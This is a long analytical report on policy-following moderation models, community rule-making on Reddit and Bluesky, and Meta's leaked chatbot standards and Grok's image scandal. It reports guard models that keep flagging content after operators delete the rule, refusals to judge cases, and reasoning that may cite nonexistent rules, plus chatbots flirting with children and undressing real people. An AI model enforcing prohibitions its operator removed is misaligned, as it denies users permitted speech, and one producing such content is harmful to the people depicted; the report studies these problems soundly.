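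Real operators use private vocabulary, particularly in games, though few policies are as strange as these. SafePyramid has no human baseline, so it can't show how well a trained moderator would apply 33 rules about a fictional world. For permissive policies, the middle-level results are more worrying, because operators often permit things by writing exceptions. However, the scores don't separate false alarms from missed violations, so they can't show whether gpt-oss-safeguard errs towards strictness.

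### Deleting one rule

A simpler experiment gets closer to the safety prior. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, started with content that broke a rule in a supplied policy. They deleted only the rule or rules that the content broke and left everything else alone. Since nothing in the remaining text forbade the content, the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. These are the shares of verdicts that changed as they should have:

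| Model | Correctly changed to safe |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |

The two Qwen entries are the same general-purpose model, run with and without step-by-step reasoning. DynaGuard, a specialised guard model trained to apply policies that users write, did worst.

Deleting a rule makes a policy more permissive on one point and leaves the content and the other rules unchanged. A model that still answers "unsafe" is enforcing a prohibition the operator has removed. If the bodybuilding forum adopted a rule against very low calorie intakes and later dropped it, a model with DynaGuard's score might keep removing most of the posts the rule had covered.

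The exact percentages may not measure obedience precisely. After a rule is deleted, a model may still flag the content because it misreads one of the remaining rules, not because of a safety prior. The score's definition also doesn't make fully clear whether it covers only content that the model flagged under the full policy. If it includes content that the model wrongly passed under that policy, a model that rarely flags anything will look obedient. This could make plain Qwen3-4B, whose F1 with the full policy was only 26.9%, look more obedient than it is.

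The researchers were also presenting a rival guard, LPG-4B, so they had an interest in showing that existing guards fall short. They did not run the experiment on gpt-oss-safeguard. That model might do better than DynaGuard because it writes out its reasoning, which helped Qwen, but this is a guess.

When Li and colleagues removed the whole policy, all three models mostly returned "safe", and their F1 fell below 6%. This doesn't fit the idea that a model enforces a fixed set of built-in prohibitions under all circumstances. A list of rules seems to make these models more likely to report a violation, even when the relevant rule is missing. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes the safety prior will provide a minimum standard, at least for these models and this material.

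CoPE's training includes something very like this experiment. The team dropped one protected group from a policy and relabelled the same posts, which taught the model that deleting a rule should change the verdict. That is a good reason to expect CoPE to do well in this experiment, but Chakrabarti and colleagues published no comparable score.

### Why some priors are hard to move

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) offers a way to think about the strength of a prior. It treats a verdict as if the model were updating a belief. The model begins with an opinion about the content, shaped by its safety training, and the policy provides evidence for or against that opinion. In terms of odds:

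odds of "unsafe" after reading the policy = odds before reading it × weight of the policy's evidence

Suppose a permissive policy counts 20 to 1 in favour of "safe". If the model began at 2 to 1 in favour of "unsafe", the odds become 2 to 20, and the chance that it answers "unsafe" is about 9%. If it began at 99 to 1, the odds become 99 to 20, and the chance is still about 83%. The same sentence in a policy can therefore settle a mild case and have little effect on a severe one. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

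The paper hypothesizes that models have very strong priors about standard, severe categories of harm when they have to answer "safe" or "unsafe". It predicts that they will follow the policy more closely if they sort content into neutral classes, such as 1 and 2, because those labels carry fewer associations from safety training. If this is right, an operator could weaken a safety prior just by renaming the answers.

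General-purpose models do respond to detailed permissions in more ordinary cases. When Majumdar and colleagues gave several models only Bluesky's short definitions of its labels, the models flagged many more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions cut the flagging rate by roughly half. The models seem to have filled gaps in the short definitions with rules stricter than Bluesky's actual policy, then applied a looser standard once the prompt specified what was allowed. Operators should therefore state explicitly what they permit, since a model may not assume that unmentioned content is allowed.

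A safety prior can also lead a model to allow things the operator forbids. Buying alcohol is normal on a shopping site but may break the rules of a company's purchasing system. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, tested whether guards could detect when AI agents broke such rules. Versions of Llama Guard often labelled clear violations as safe, presumably because buying something isn't among the dangers they had learned to detect.

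### What is known about gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to follow the written policy it receives, but the scores on two public datasets in its technical report are weak evidence that it does. OpenAI used its own internal safety policies for one dataset and a short prompt adapted from them for the other. It had built the model from one already trained on its own rules, so the policy in both tests probably agreed with what the model had already learned. The report contains no test with a policy that permits what OpenAI would forbid.

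Some people outside OpenAI have started to look at what the model prefers. In December 2025, ROOST, Hugging Face and OpenAI held a hackathon in San Francisco for 75 participants. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, describes one project that tried to find gpt-oss-safeguard's inherent preferences by giving it controversial statements without any policy and checking whether it called them "good". Their account doesn't include the project's results.

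The hackathon test is worth running, but even a clear result wouldn't show how the model behaves under a permissive policy. The models that Li and colleagues tested allowed nearly all content when they had no policy, but often kept flagging content when only the relevant rule was removed. A model could therefore look neutral in the hackathon test and still flag content that an operator's policy permits.

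A better test would measure how often the model still flags content after the tester deletes the rule against it, and how often it still allows harmless content after the tester adds a rule against it. If the model fails equally often in both cases, it is probably just bad at reading policies. If it fails much more often after deletions, especially on severe subjects, a safety prior is the better explanation.

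Models sometimes refuse to judge a case, which also stops the operator's policy from taking effect. When given whole policies in SafePyramid, GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b only 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these cases from the accuracy scores. Wen and colleagues had to replace Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version because Gemini 2.5 Pro automatically blocked the outputs of their test.

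### Small changes in wording and order

A model can give different verdicts under two policies that mean the same thing. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), by Palla and co-authors, for the finding that models given a policy directly can be inconsistent because they are sensitive to minor changes in phrasing. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, cite it for the same warning and note that it also raises questions of organisational governance and accountability. These questions follow from the technical problem, because if swapping in a synonym can change which posts are removed, whoever edits the policy for style is also changing how it works in practice.

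Li and colleagues tested an even more trivial change by giving models the same list of rules in its original order, in reverse order and in random order. Reordering the rules should not have changed the verdicts.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy over reorderings | Consistency of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
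| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard lost more than 7 points, while GuardReasoner, another specialised guard, gained more than 6. The second row shows why an operator shouldn't rely on average accuracy alone. Qwen with reasoning was about as accurate after the shuffle as before it, but its verdicts were only 89% consistent across the different orders. Changing the order would therefore restore some people's posts and remove others', with little effect on the average.

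An operator can adapt Binocular Labeling to look for this problem by having a language model paraphrase the policy, running a few hundred old posts under both versions, and reading the posts where the verdicts differ. This takes much less work than collecting training data, and a volunteer moderator could do it. It won't reveal a prior that affects the verdicts under both versions in the same way, but deleting a rule from the policy might.

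### Whether the written reasons can be trusted

OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning may not reflect the supplied policy, so a moderator cannot rely on it to learn which rule the model applied.

OpenAI deliberately did not directly reward or punish the model for the content of its reasoning, so that the text would remain useful for monitoring how the model reaches its decisions. Training a model to give reasons that look proper might teach it to hide improper ones. The drawback is that the reasoning may be wrong or may mention rules that don't exist.

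If the model's reasoning on the 1,200-calorie post mentions a ban on promoting disordered eating that the forum doesn't have, a moderator can infer that the safety prior probably influenced the verdict. Reasoning that cites the forum's actual rules is weaker evidence that the model followed them, because the model may have reached its verdict for other reasons and then found a rule to cite.

In the study by Majumdar and colleagues, models cited only part of Bluesky's policy. Of its 177 rules, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. Some of those rules may not have been relevant to the posts, but an operator who saw this pattern would have reason to check whether the uncited rules had any effect.

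The experiment by Li and colleagues can serve as that check. The operator takes a post that the model flagged, deletes the rule the model cited and runs the post again. If the verdict doesn't change and no other rule applies, the cited rule didn't decide the case. CoPE gives no reasons, but the operator can still run this test on it by deleting the rule that a moderator thinks applies.

### Policies in other languages

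Most of the evidence comes from English. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained and tested CoPE only on English, although its underlying model supports other languages. They acknowledge that operators working in other languages must choose between an unvalidated system and older tools that work less well.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 other languages, but with general-knowledge exam questions in a chat. OpenAI says this doesn't directly assess how well the models classify content under a policy. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. A model that does worse on exam questions in Yoruba may also read a Yoruba policy less well, and could then fall back more often on what it learned in training. OpenAI's report has no figures to confirm or rule this out.

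Mozilla.ai, the Mozilla Foundation's AI company, wrote policies in English and Farsi for *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* and tested them on questions that refugees might ask. In one, an Iranian asylum seeker asks whether his parents can use cryptocurrency to send him money for his studies, and which rules exempt education from financial sanctions. A model trained to look for sanctions evasion might flag this, while an aid organisation would probably want it answered. The experiment tested three other guards, but not gpt-oss-safeguard. Chang and colleagues report that another hackathon team tested models with non-English policies and prompts for humanitarian aid, but they again give no results.

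### An undisclosed minimum, or an unwritten rule

A model's leftover safety prior would be a poor substitute for a real minimum standard, because no one has agreed on what it contains and it may vary between models, between languages and even between two orderings of the same rules. People who want a uniform minimum might still welcome it, since the model may flag something terrible that the operator forgot to ban or deliberately allowed.

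The safety prior that a developer builds into a model may also be easy to remove. Baracaldo and colleagues point out that further training can break a model's safety alignment, and anyone who downloads open weights can train them further. A small forum that never knew about the prior will keep it, even though a determined operator could remove it.

For those who favour pluralism, the same prior is a rule that the operator didn't write and can't edit, and members whose posts are removed because of it won't find it in the written policy. A strong prior would probably cause the most trouble for the communities with the most to gain from writing their own policies, such as a support group where people describe past self-harm, or a forum where drug users warn each other about a contaminated batch. These communities need to allow posts that resemble what safety training teaches models to flag.

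Developers could help both sides by running the deletion test on their own models and publishing the results for each kind of harm. If a model still flags 95% of instructions for making explosives after the operator deletes the relevant rule, operators should know that before they choose it. They should also know if it does the same with frank talk about dieting.

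## Reddit and Bluesky: how far communities' rules differ, and who writes them

The case for letting operators write the rules depends on two assumptions, that communities want different rules and that policy writers act on the community's behalf. Both can be checked on Reddit and Bluesky, which already let people outside the company set some of the rules.

Reddit consists of more than a million forums called subreddits. Anyone can start one, and volunteer moderators write and enforce its rules. Reddit's site-wide policies apply to every subreddit, and the company can ban a subreddit that breaks them.

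### What moderators removed

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, studied moderators' actions rather than their posted rules. From May 2016 to March 2017, they recorded Reddit comments as they appeared and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They kept about 2.8 million removed comments from the 100 English-language subreddits with the most removals.

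Each comment appeared in only one subreddit, so the researchers had to estimate whether moderators of the other 99 would have removed it. They trained a separate classifier for each subreddit, using comments its moderators had removed and an equal number they had left up. Then they ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers.

The researchers treated a comment as breaking a norm shared across Reddit if at least 96 classifiers would have removed it. They also grouped subreddits whose classifiers would remove similar comments. This gave six groups of 3 to 43 subreddits, and four subreddits that matched no others. Software sorted the comments into 100 topics, and three people tried to work out which norm the comments in each topic broke, but gave up on 32 of the topics.

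| Who enforces the norm | Norms found | Examples of what moderators remove |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all subreddits | 8 | Racist or homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, personal attacks, links to pornography |
| A group of subreddits | 21 | Jokes (a group that includes r/science and r/AskHistorians), links to illegal live streams (mostly gaming forums), comments that only say thanks |
| One subreddit | 15 | High-school science theories (r/askscience), arguing with the person who posted (r/creepyPMs, a support forum) |

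Local norms outnumber shared ones by 36 to 8, although four of the single-subreddit norms also appear in the group list. These counts don't show how many removals each norm causes.

One norm peculiar to r/askscience bans diet advice and pro-anorexic content. The example is a comment by someone describing losing up to 20 pounds in three weeks and going days with hardly any food. The sample contains no bodybuilding or eating-disorder forum, so it can't directly test the two policies for the 1,200-calorie post. It does suggest that communities don't generally agree about this kind of material, although most of them may never have had to deal with it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call these untested rules "passive norms", and their classifiers can't detect them.

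The agreement in the study was also predicted by classifiers rather than observed. They had an average F1 of 71.4% and worked from words and short phrases, so they were probably better at spotting slurs than anything that depends on context. However, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) again found eight shared norms when it required only 85 of the 100 classifiers to agree.

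### A floor made from what communities agree on

These results seem to favour the same minimum set of prohibitions for every operator, with local rules added to it. Most communities already enforce the shared norms, so requiring them would change little. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest these norms as sensible defaults for new communities.

Some of the eight norms are odd as a minimum standard, though. Two protect the people in charge. Moderators nearly everywhere remove abuse and criticism of moderators, which the researchers call problematic, and attacks on Reddit itself. A third norm concerns views on Donald Trump that oppose those of the subreddit. Moderators remove comments for or against him depending on the subreddit, so no single rule about which side to remove could apply to all of them.

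The list also leaves out things many people would expect, such as hostility towards Muslims and immigrants, which broke the norms of only one group of subreddits (r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool). Child sexual abuse material is missing too, presumably because the study covered only text.

Somebody therefore has to judge which rules belong in a floor. Counting the rules communities agree on can't settle this, because agreement mainly shows which rules would meet little resistance. Even that agreement may not be fully independent, since Reddit's site-wide policies already applied to all 100 subreddits.

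A floor would also miss most of what communities care about. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) measured 97 popular subreddits against the eight shared norms, so it deliberately ignored comments that broke only local rules. An auditor who checked only a floor would ignore them too, and would pass an eating disorder recovery forum full of calorie counts even if the forum's own rules banned them.

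### Rules that nobody wrote down

A policy-following model needs a written policy, and many communities don't have an adequate one. Most of the norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found did not appear in the subreddits' published rules. They also cite *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), a study of 100,000 subreddits, and report that about half of all subreddits have no explicit rules.

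Published rules can also be a poor guide to what moderators do. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) compared models on removals from 97 subreddits. Models that were told which subreddit a comment came from consistently beat those that weren't, which supports the idea that communities differ. But for the more specific rules, the criteria moderators applied often couldn't be inferred from the official wording.

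*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether models can apply such rules. It covers 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules, from 1,989 Reddit communities in nine languages. The model receives a comment and the community's rules and must identify which rule the comment breaks, if any. Each violation is paired with an acceptable comment from the same discussion, so a model that always answers "no rule broken" scores 50%.

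OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% from the comment alone, and 57.7% at best when it also saw the surrounding discussion and other context, in the figures that Mazzoni and Failla reprint. Newer models may do better, but Kachwala and colleagues found that larger models and more context helped only a little. The difficulty depends on the type of rule. These are GPT-5.2's scores with full context:

| Type of rule | Exactly right |
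|---|---|
| Civility | 69% |
| Self-promotion | 63% |
| Hate speech | 53% |
| Post titles | 45% |
| Posts allowed only on certain days | 42% |
| Location-based rules | 30% |

A model that never moderated anything would have scored better on the last three. The models do best on civility, which communities share, and badly on several rules that make a community distinctive. Hate speech is an exception, because communities share that norm too, yet GPT-5.2 barely beat the baseline on it. The scoring is also strict, since a model gets no credit for catching a violation if it names the wrong rule.

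Past decisions can supply some of what the written rules leave out. Mazzoni and Failla gave a model called Jev the complete rules of the six largest communities in the benchmark. When they added the five most similar past decisions from the same subreddit, its score rose from 52.7% to 65.1%. Across the whole test set, which includes many smaller communities, it rose from 48.4% to 53.6%, probably because a small forum has fewer relevant decisions. Laya, an open-source alternative, gained 1.4 points on the whole test set and lost 1.4 in the six large communities. Small communities were supposed to gain most from writing their own policies, but they may have too few past decisions to help a model apply them well.

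Training on moderation records seems to help models identify the rule that a comment breaks. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records from Reddit and the similar network Lemmy. The models beat earlier systems and also worked on communities and rules they had not seen in training. An operator may therefore do better with a small model trained for this task than with a large general one.

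A community may not have a single standard for a model to learn. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 mostly political or controversial subreddits that publish their logs. In about one case in seven, two moderators made opposite decisions about the same content. Trolling was a common cause, because moderators have to guess what the poster intended.

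Almost half of these disputes involved an automated decision, often made by a crude keyword filter. In one case, Reddit's AutoModerator removed a joke about keeping one's body fat up until spring because the writer had called himself a "europoor", which matched a filter for racist words. A human moderator restored it. A model that reads the policy would probably avoid that kind of mistake, an advantage over the tools many volunteers have now.

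Alipour and colleagues gave Llama 70B, an open-weight model, each subreddit's description and rules. Its F1 score, averaged over removals and approvals, was 0.61 where human moderators had agreed and about 0.51, close to guessing, where they had disagreed. If moderators disagree about what a rule means, whoever turns it into a policy for the model has to choose one interpretation.

### What Bluesky fixes and what it leaves to users

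Bluesky divides the power differently, by letting outside providers add their own moderation. Jay Graber, then its chief executive, proposed this in *Composable Moderation* (2023), and the company introduced the system in March 2024. The company said in its announcement, which Belshaw quotes in *Bluesky's approach to decentralised moderation*, that no single firm can get online safety right for every country, culture and community.

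The outside providers are called labellers. A labeller attaches labels such as "rude" or "satire" to posts and accounts, and the user's app hides the post, covers it with a warning or shows it normally, depending on the settings. Bluesky's *Labels and moderation* describes a stack of separate systems, which work roughly like this:

| Layer | Who decides | What a user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the network | The companies that run the servers, within local law | Almost nothing |
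| Bluesky's own moderation, built into its app | Bluesky | How the app handles some labels, but not whether the layer applies |
| Extra labellers | Whoever runs each one | Which ones to use, and what each label does |
| Mutes and blocks | The user | Everything |

The first layer deals with illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, and with abuse of the network itself. The second enforces the company's community guidelines. Bluesky recommends that other apps on the network also have at least one built-in moderation service and let users add more.

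Labellers vary a lot. White, in *Thoughts tagged "content moderation"*, lists labellers that mark AI-generated images, hide spoilers, warn people with phobias or label posts of beans. Others add a complete second layer of moderation. Bluesky mentions AI models as one way to produce labels, so a group could write its own policy and run a labeller using a model that follows it.

A labeller for people recovering from eating disorders could mark every post that mentions calories or weight. Its subscribers would never see the 1,200-calorie question, but bodybuilders who didn't subscribe would see it and could answer it. Each reader chooses which policy to apply to the post, whereas on an ordinary forum the operator decides whether anybody sees it.

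Extra labellers can only make Bluesky's moderation stricter. They add to the company's own moderation, so they can hide more but can't restore what it has taken down. A group that wanted looser rules would need a different app, and its posts might still be invisible to everyone using Bluesky's app.

Bluesky's *AT Moderation Architecture* says its aim is to separate authority over moderation from ownership of the infrastructure. A forum owner who installs gpt-oss-safeguard usually controls the moderation, the infrastructure and the policy. Like that owner, the people who run a Bluesky labeller don't have to consult anyone, and they don't even have to accept reports, but a subscriber can drop the labeller without losing their account or contacts.

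### Communities as authors

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister and a co-founder of ROOST, has argued that communities should write policies for open models themselves. In remarks made shortly after the release of gpt-oss-safeguard and available on the transcript site SayIt, Tang described a model that could take in "communal policies" and was small enough for a laptop or a community server, and called the approach "Bring Your Own Policy". In a longer text, also on SayIt, Tang argued that Silicon Valley would no longer set the boundaries of safety alone, because communities around the world could adjust them to their own circumstances at any time.

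Tang argues that the model can apply local law and custom, that the public can audit its reasoning, and that small platforms that can't afford many human moderators can still protect their users. The last claim is the most straightforward. The public can audit the reasoning only if the operator publishes it, and OpenAI advises against showing it to general users. Tang also says that OpenAI imposes no preset stance, which is too strong if the model keeps a safety prior from its training.

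Tang's example for the first part is awkward because it shows that a policy can be local without the people it governs having had any part in making it. Tang points out that insulting the monarch is illegal in Thailand, while foreigners elsewhere can discuss the subject freely. A model that followed Thai law would fit the local context, but the rule comes from the state, and some of the Thai users whose posts the model removed might want to change it.

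Tang's texts propose an approach but don't report a trial of it. The closest thing to a trial seems to be Reddit's Rules Hub, an optional tool that uses AI to judge whether a post violates the intent of a subreddit's rules. Moderators choose whether it flags posts for review or removes them automatically. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities by August 2026 and planned a wider release later in the year, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026).

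The number of communities is evidence that Reddit can offer such a tool widely, but not that the tool works well. In a secondhand account from the design company ZURB, one moderator complained that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. ZURB also quotes a Reddit vice-president as saying that the tool is "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator. Rules Hub also differs from Tang's proposal because Reddit provides the system, and each subreddit's moderators, rather than its members, control how it acts.

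In a real trial, members of a community would draft the policy and run it on a model they control. Researchers would then compare the model's verdicts with those of experienced moderators, and ask members, including those whose posts the model removed, whether they accept the result.

### Variety among operators and a say for users

Communities can have different rules without their members having a say in them, because operators who write their own rules may consult nobody. Ten forum owners, for example, could each write a different policy alone. Members could also have a say without any variety, if a single large platform let them vote on one policy. The pluralism argument often treats variety and members having a say as the same thing.

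Rules vary widely across Reddit's communities, and the moderators who set them are at least members of those communities. But Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that moderators in nearly every community removed comments criticising moderators. Most of these comments came from members unhappy about particular removals, the lack of a formal way to appeal or the lack of transparency. The study puts criticism and abuse under one norm, and its example is plain abuse, so it can't show how much polite criticism was removed.

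Members also have no formal say when moderators disagree with each other. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, human moderators who reversed another moderator's decision had served 51 days longer on average than the colleague they overruled. The researchers see this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. That may be right, but it also means that seniority influences the outcome.

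An operator could involve users more easily with a policy-following model than with a fixed-taxonomy classifier. It could publish the policy, let members propose a change, and run both versions on last month's posts. Members would see which posts the change would remove before they voted. The model's errors would make the comparison less accurate, but a volunteer could organise it without training a model. Neither gpt-oss-safeguard nor its licence requires an operator to do any of this.

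### When users can leave

Defenders of operator choice can reply that users don't need a vote if they can leave. An operator with bad rules will lose members to one with better rules, and that threat gives it a reason to listen. This is a good reply for many hobby forums. A Reddit user who dislikes one subreddit's rules can start another, and a Bluesky user can quickly unsubscribe from a labeller.

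Bluesky was built partly to make leaving easier. On most platforms, users who leave lose their account, contacts and history. Bluesky users can switch to another app, or move their data to another host, and keep their access to the network. Running your own server was not yet seamless, according to Techdirt (2024), though moving to someone else's takes less skill.

Those losses are greatest for people who depend on the community. Someone who has spent three years on a recovery forum may know nobody else who understands the illness, and is unlikely to compare moderation policies during a relapse. A new forum with better rules would have no members at first. Other people use a service that a school or an employer chose for them.

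Members who want to leave for better rules also need to know what the rules are. If the operator keeps its policy private, a member can't tell whether another forum would treat the same posts differently. Competition also serves the majority of a forum's members better than it serves a minority whose departure the operator would hardly notice.

A forum's policy can also affect people who aren't members and so can't leave. If it allows members to post a stranger's home address, the stranger has no account to close and no vote on the policy, even if the members chose it freely.

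## Meta's leaked chatbot standards: how a permissive policy was found and answered for

Operators often keep the working version of their rules private, so people may not know about a permissive policy they would object to. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that covered what the company's chatbots could say and draw. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

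Meta developed the model, built the chatbots and operated them on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. No policy-following open model was involved. Meta's staff and contractors used the standards to decide which replies were acceptable while they built and trained the chatbots. The case shows how a permissive policy came to light and what it took to change it, but it can't show what happens when an operator gives its own rules to another company's model.

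### What the standards allowed

The document ran to more than 200 pages. According to its own text, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. These are some of the rules that Horwitz reported:

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or sensual conversation with a child; praising a child's looks | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
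| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech in general |
| False claims | A made-up story that a living British royal has a sexually transmitted infection, if labelled untrue | The same story without the label |
| Violent images | Adults, even elderly ones, being punched or kicked | Death or gore |

One of the acceptable replies praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old in adoring terms.

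The standards were permissive largely because of their exceptions and worked examples. They banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people for their protected characteristics. Meta could have published an honest one-page summary saying its chatbots may not use hate speech, and readers would not have guessed what the exception allowed.

In Meta's defence, the document warned that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Content rules often set the limit of what a company will tolerate. But when the same rules guide training, trainers have no reason to correct a reply marked acceptable.

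Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform allowing a user to post troubling material is different from a platform producing it. She thought the legal questions were still unanswered, but that the moral and technical difference was clear. Meta's standards governed what its own product would write to a child, rather than which user posts it would leave up.

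### What Meta changed

Reuters sent Meta questions in early August. Before the story appeared mid-month, Meta had removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which he said prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent.

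This doesn't explain why so many departments had approved the passages. Meta seems to have had a general policy that prohibited such conversations and a detailed working document that allowed some of them, and trainers used the working document. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about. The company also refused to release the new version, so outsiders could not verify what had changed.

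The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. A company can explain such behaviour as a malfunction or blame users for tricking the model. The leaked document showed that Meta had classed some such conversations as acceptable, which made either explanation much harder to believe.

Internal messages made public in January 2026 showed how the rules came to be so loose. New Mexico's attorney general had obtained them through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. In January 2024, around the time the chatbots came out, Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to offer adults romantic AI characters under 18, according to Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026). According to a summary of a meeting that February, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's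 chief executive, wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and a message built around choice and non-censorship. In March, employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls.

None of the messages came from Zuckerberg. Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking and pointed out that the same documents show Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and stop adults from creating underage romantic characters. Still, choice and non-censorship are also the main arguments for letting operators write their own rules, and by this account, the staff responsible for child safety at Meta were overruled partly on those grounds.

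### The inquiries and the lawsuits

Legislators reacted within days. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the Reuters story. Senator Edward Markey argued in a letter published by his office that Meta had revised the rules only because Reuters exposed them. Markey had already written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, but people outside Meta learned what the rules were only through the leak. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered Meta and six other companies to provide information about their companion chatbots.

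The largest penalties came from a lawsuit that began before the leak. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to young people on its platforms, and the chatbots became one part of a much larger case. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading young users about safety. In August a judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares, and ordered it to pay another $567 million.

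The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) also requires Meta to stop minors in the state from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots. Adults there may not use the chatbots to simulate or discuss such exchanges with a minor. Meta had expressed surprise at the trial that people were not using the chatbots as instructed. The judge replied that mischievous and malicious use was to be expected. His factual finding on the chatbots cites testimony by an expert on online child exploitation, not the leaked standards.

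The order is limited to five years, according to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) adds that it protects only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for Meta to introduce the new features. The judge also refused to appoint an independent child safety monitor because he found the state's plan for one too vague. The state must therefore check compliance itself or delegate the work, and return to court if Meta falls short. Meta said it would appeal.

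Later that month Meta agreed to settle another 2023 suit, brought by a large group of states, for up to $17 billion over ten years. The terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) include an independent auditor with wide access to information and a ban on misleading statements about safety features. The terms still needed court approval when the states announced them. Most of those listed concern time limits, notifications and other features of Facebook and Instagram, and none mentions chatbots.

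Meta removed the passages on children more than eighteen months after the internal warnings of January 2024, and within a couple of weeks of questions from Reuters that prompted the change. A court first ordered a limit on the chatbots a year after that.

### Grok's images were public from the start

Authorities moved much faster against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok and the social network X. Around the turn of 2026, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women but also some children, and Grok posted many of the results as public replies. Like Meta, xAI both developed and operated its chatbot. Its usage terms already prohibited pornographic images of real people, but the product, which offered a "spicy" mode for adult material, was looser than the written policy.

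On 9 January, X limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. On 14 January, California's attorney general announced an investigation into xAI, and X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January.

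Anyone on X could see the pictures, and the people in them could complain, so nobody needed a leaked document to discover the problem. Conversations with Meta's chatbots were private, and a child who received a romantic message from one might not have recognised it as something to report.

### The same routes for a small operator

Suppose that a company of three people runs a companion chatbot for a few thousand users. It has downloaded both the chatbot and a policy-following model that checks the replies, so the models' developers can't step in, and it hasn't published the policy. The remaining routes look like this:

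| Route | What happened with Meta | What could happen with the small operator |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | Reuters obtained a document that many staff and contractors used | Perhaps only the founders have read the policy |
| Press | Reporters' questions led Meta to remove passages | Reporters may never hear of the service, and it has less of a reputation to protect |
| Legislators | Senators demanded explanations | They are unlikely to notice before a scandal |
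| Regulators | The Federal Trade Commission demanded information | They can ask for the policy if they know about the operator and it is within their reach |
| Courts | Discovery produced internal messages, and a judge restricted the chatbots | Discovery can still work, but somebody needs grounds to sue, and an old policy may no longer exist |

The legal powers in the last two rows don't depend on who trained the model, but somebody has to suspect a problem before using them. In Meta's case, the suspicion came from press reports and thousands of employees. If one founder wrote a 500-word policy and later overwrote it, there might be no trace of it.

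Testing from outside would probably work best. A researcher, parent or investigator could open an account, behave as a 14-year-old might, and record the replies. This could show harmful behaviour without access to the policy, but not whether the operator had permitted it, the model had misread a strict policy, or the filter had been switched off. To settle that, somebody would need the policy text in use at the time.

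### Could operators always be this permissive?

Defenders of policy-following models reasonably reply that a model that reads a policy adds little permissiveness, because a platform could always moderate loosely or not at all. The Meta and xAI cases support this, since both companies were permissive without giving a policy to another company's model.

How much a permissive policy harms users depends on what the operator would have used instead. Even a lenient policy is better than no filter at all, but it may miss content that a general fixed-taxonomy classifier would have caught.

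That second possibility matters most when the classifier is the only filter on a model that generates text or images. People can further train an open-weight chatbot until it stops refusing sexual requests, and the small company might have chosen such a chatbot for its adult customers. Many general classifiers include a category for sexual material involving minors by default, but a policy-following model comes with no written rules. If the founders write rules on suicide and privacy but forget about age, "safe" is the correct verdict under those rules for a romantic message to a 14-year-old.

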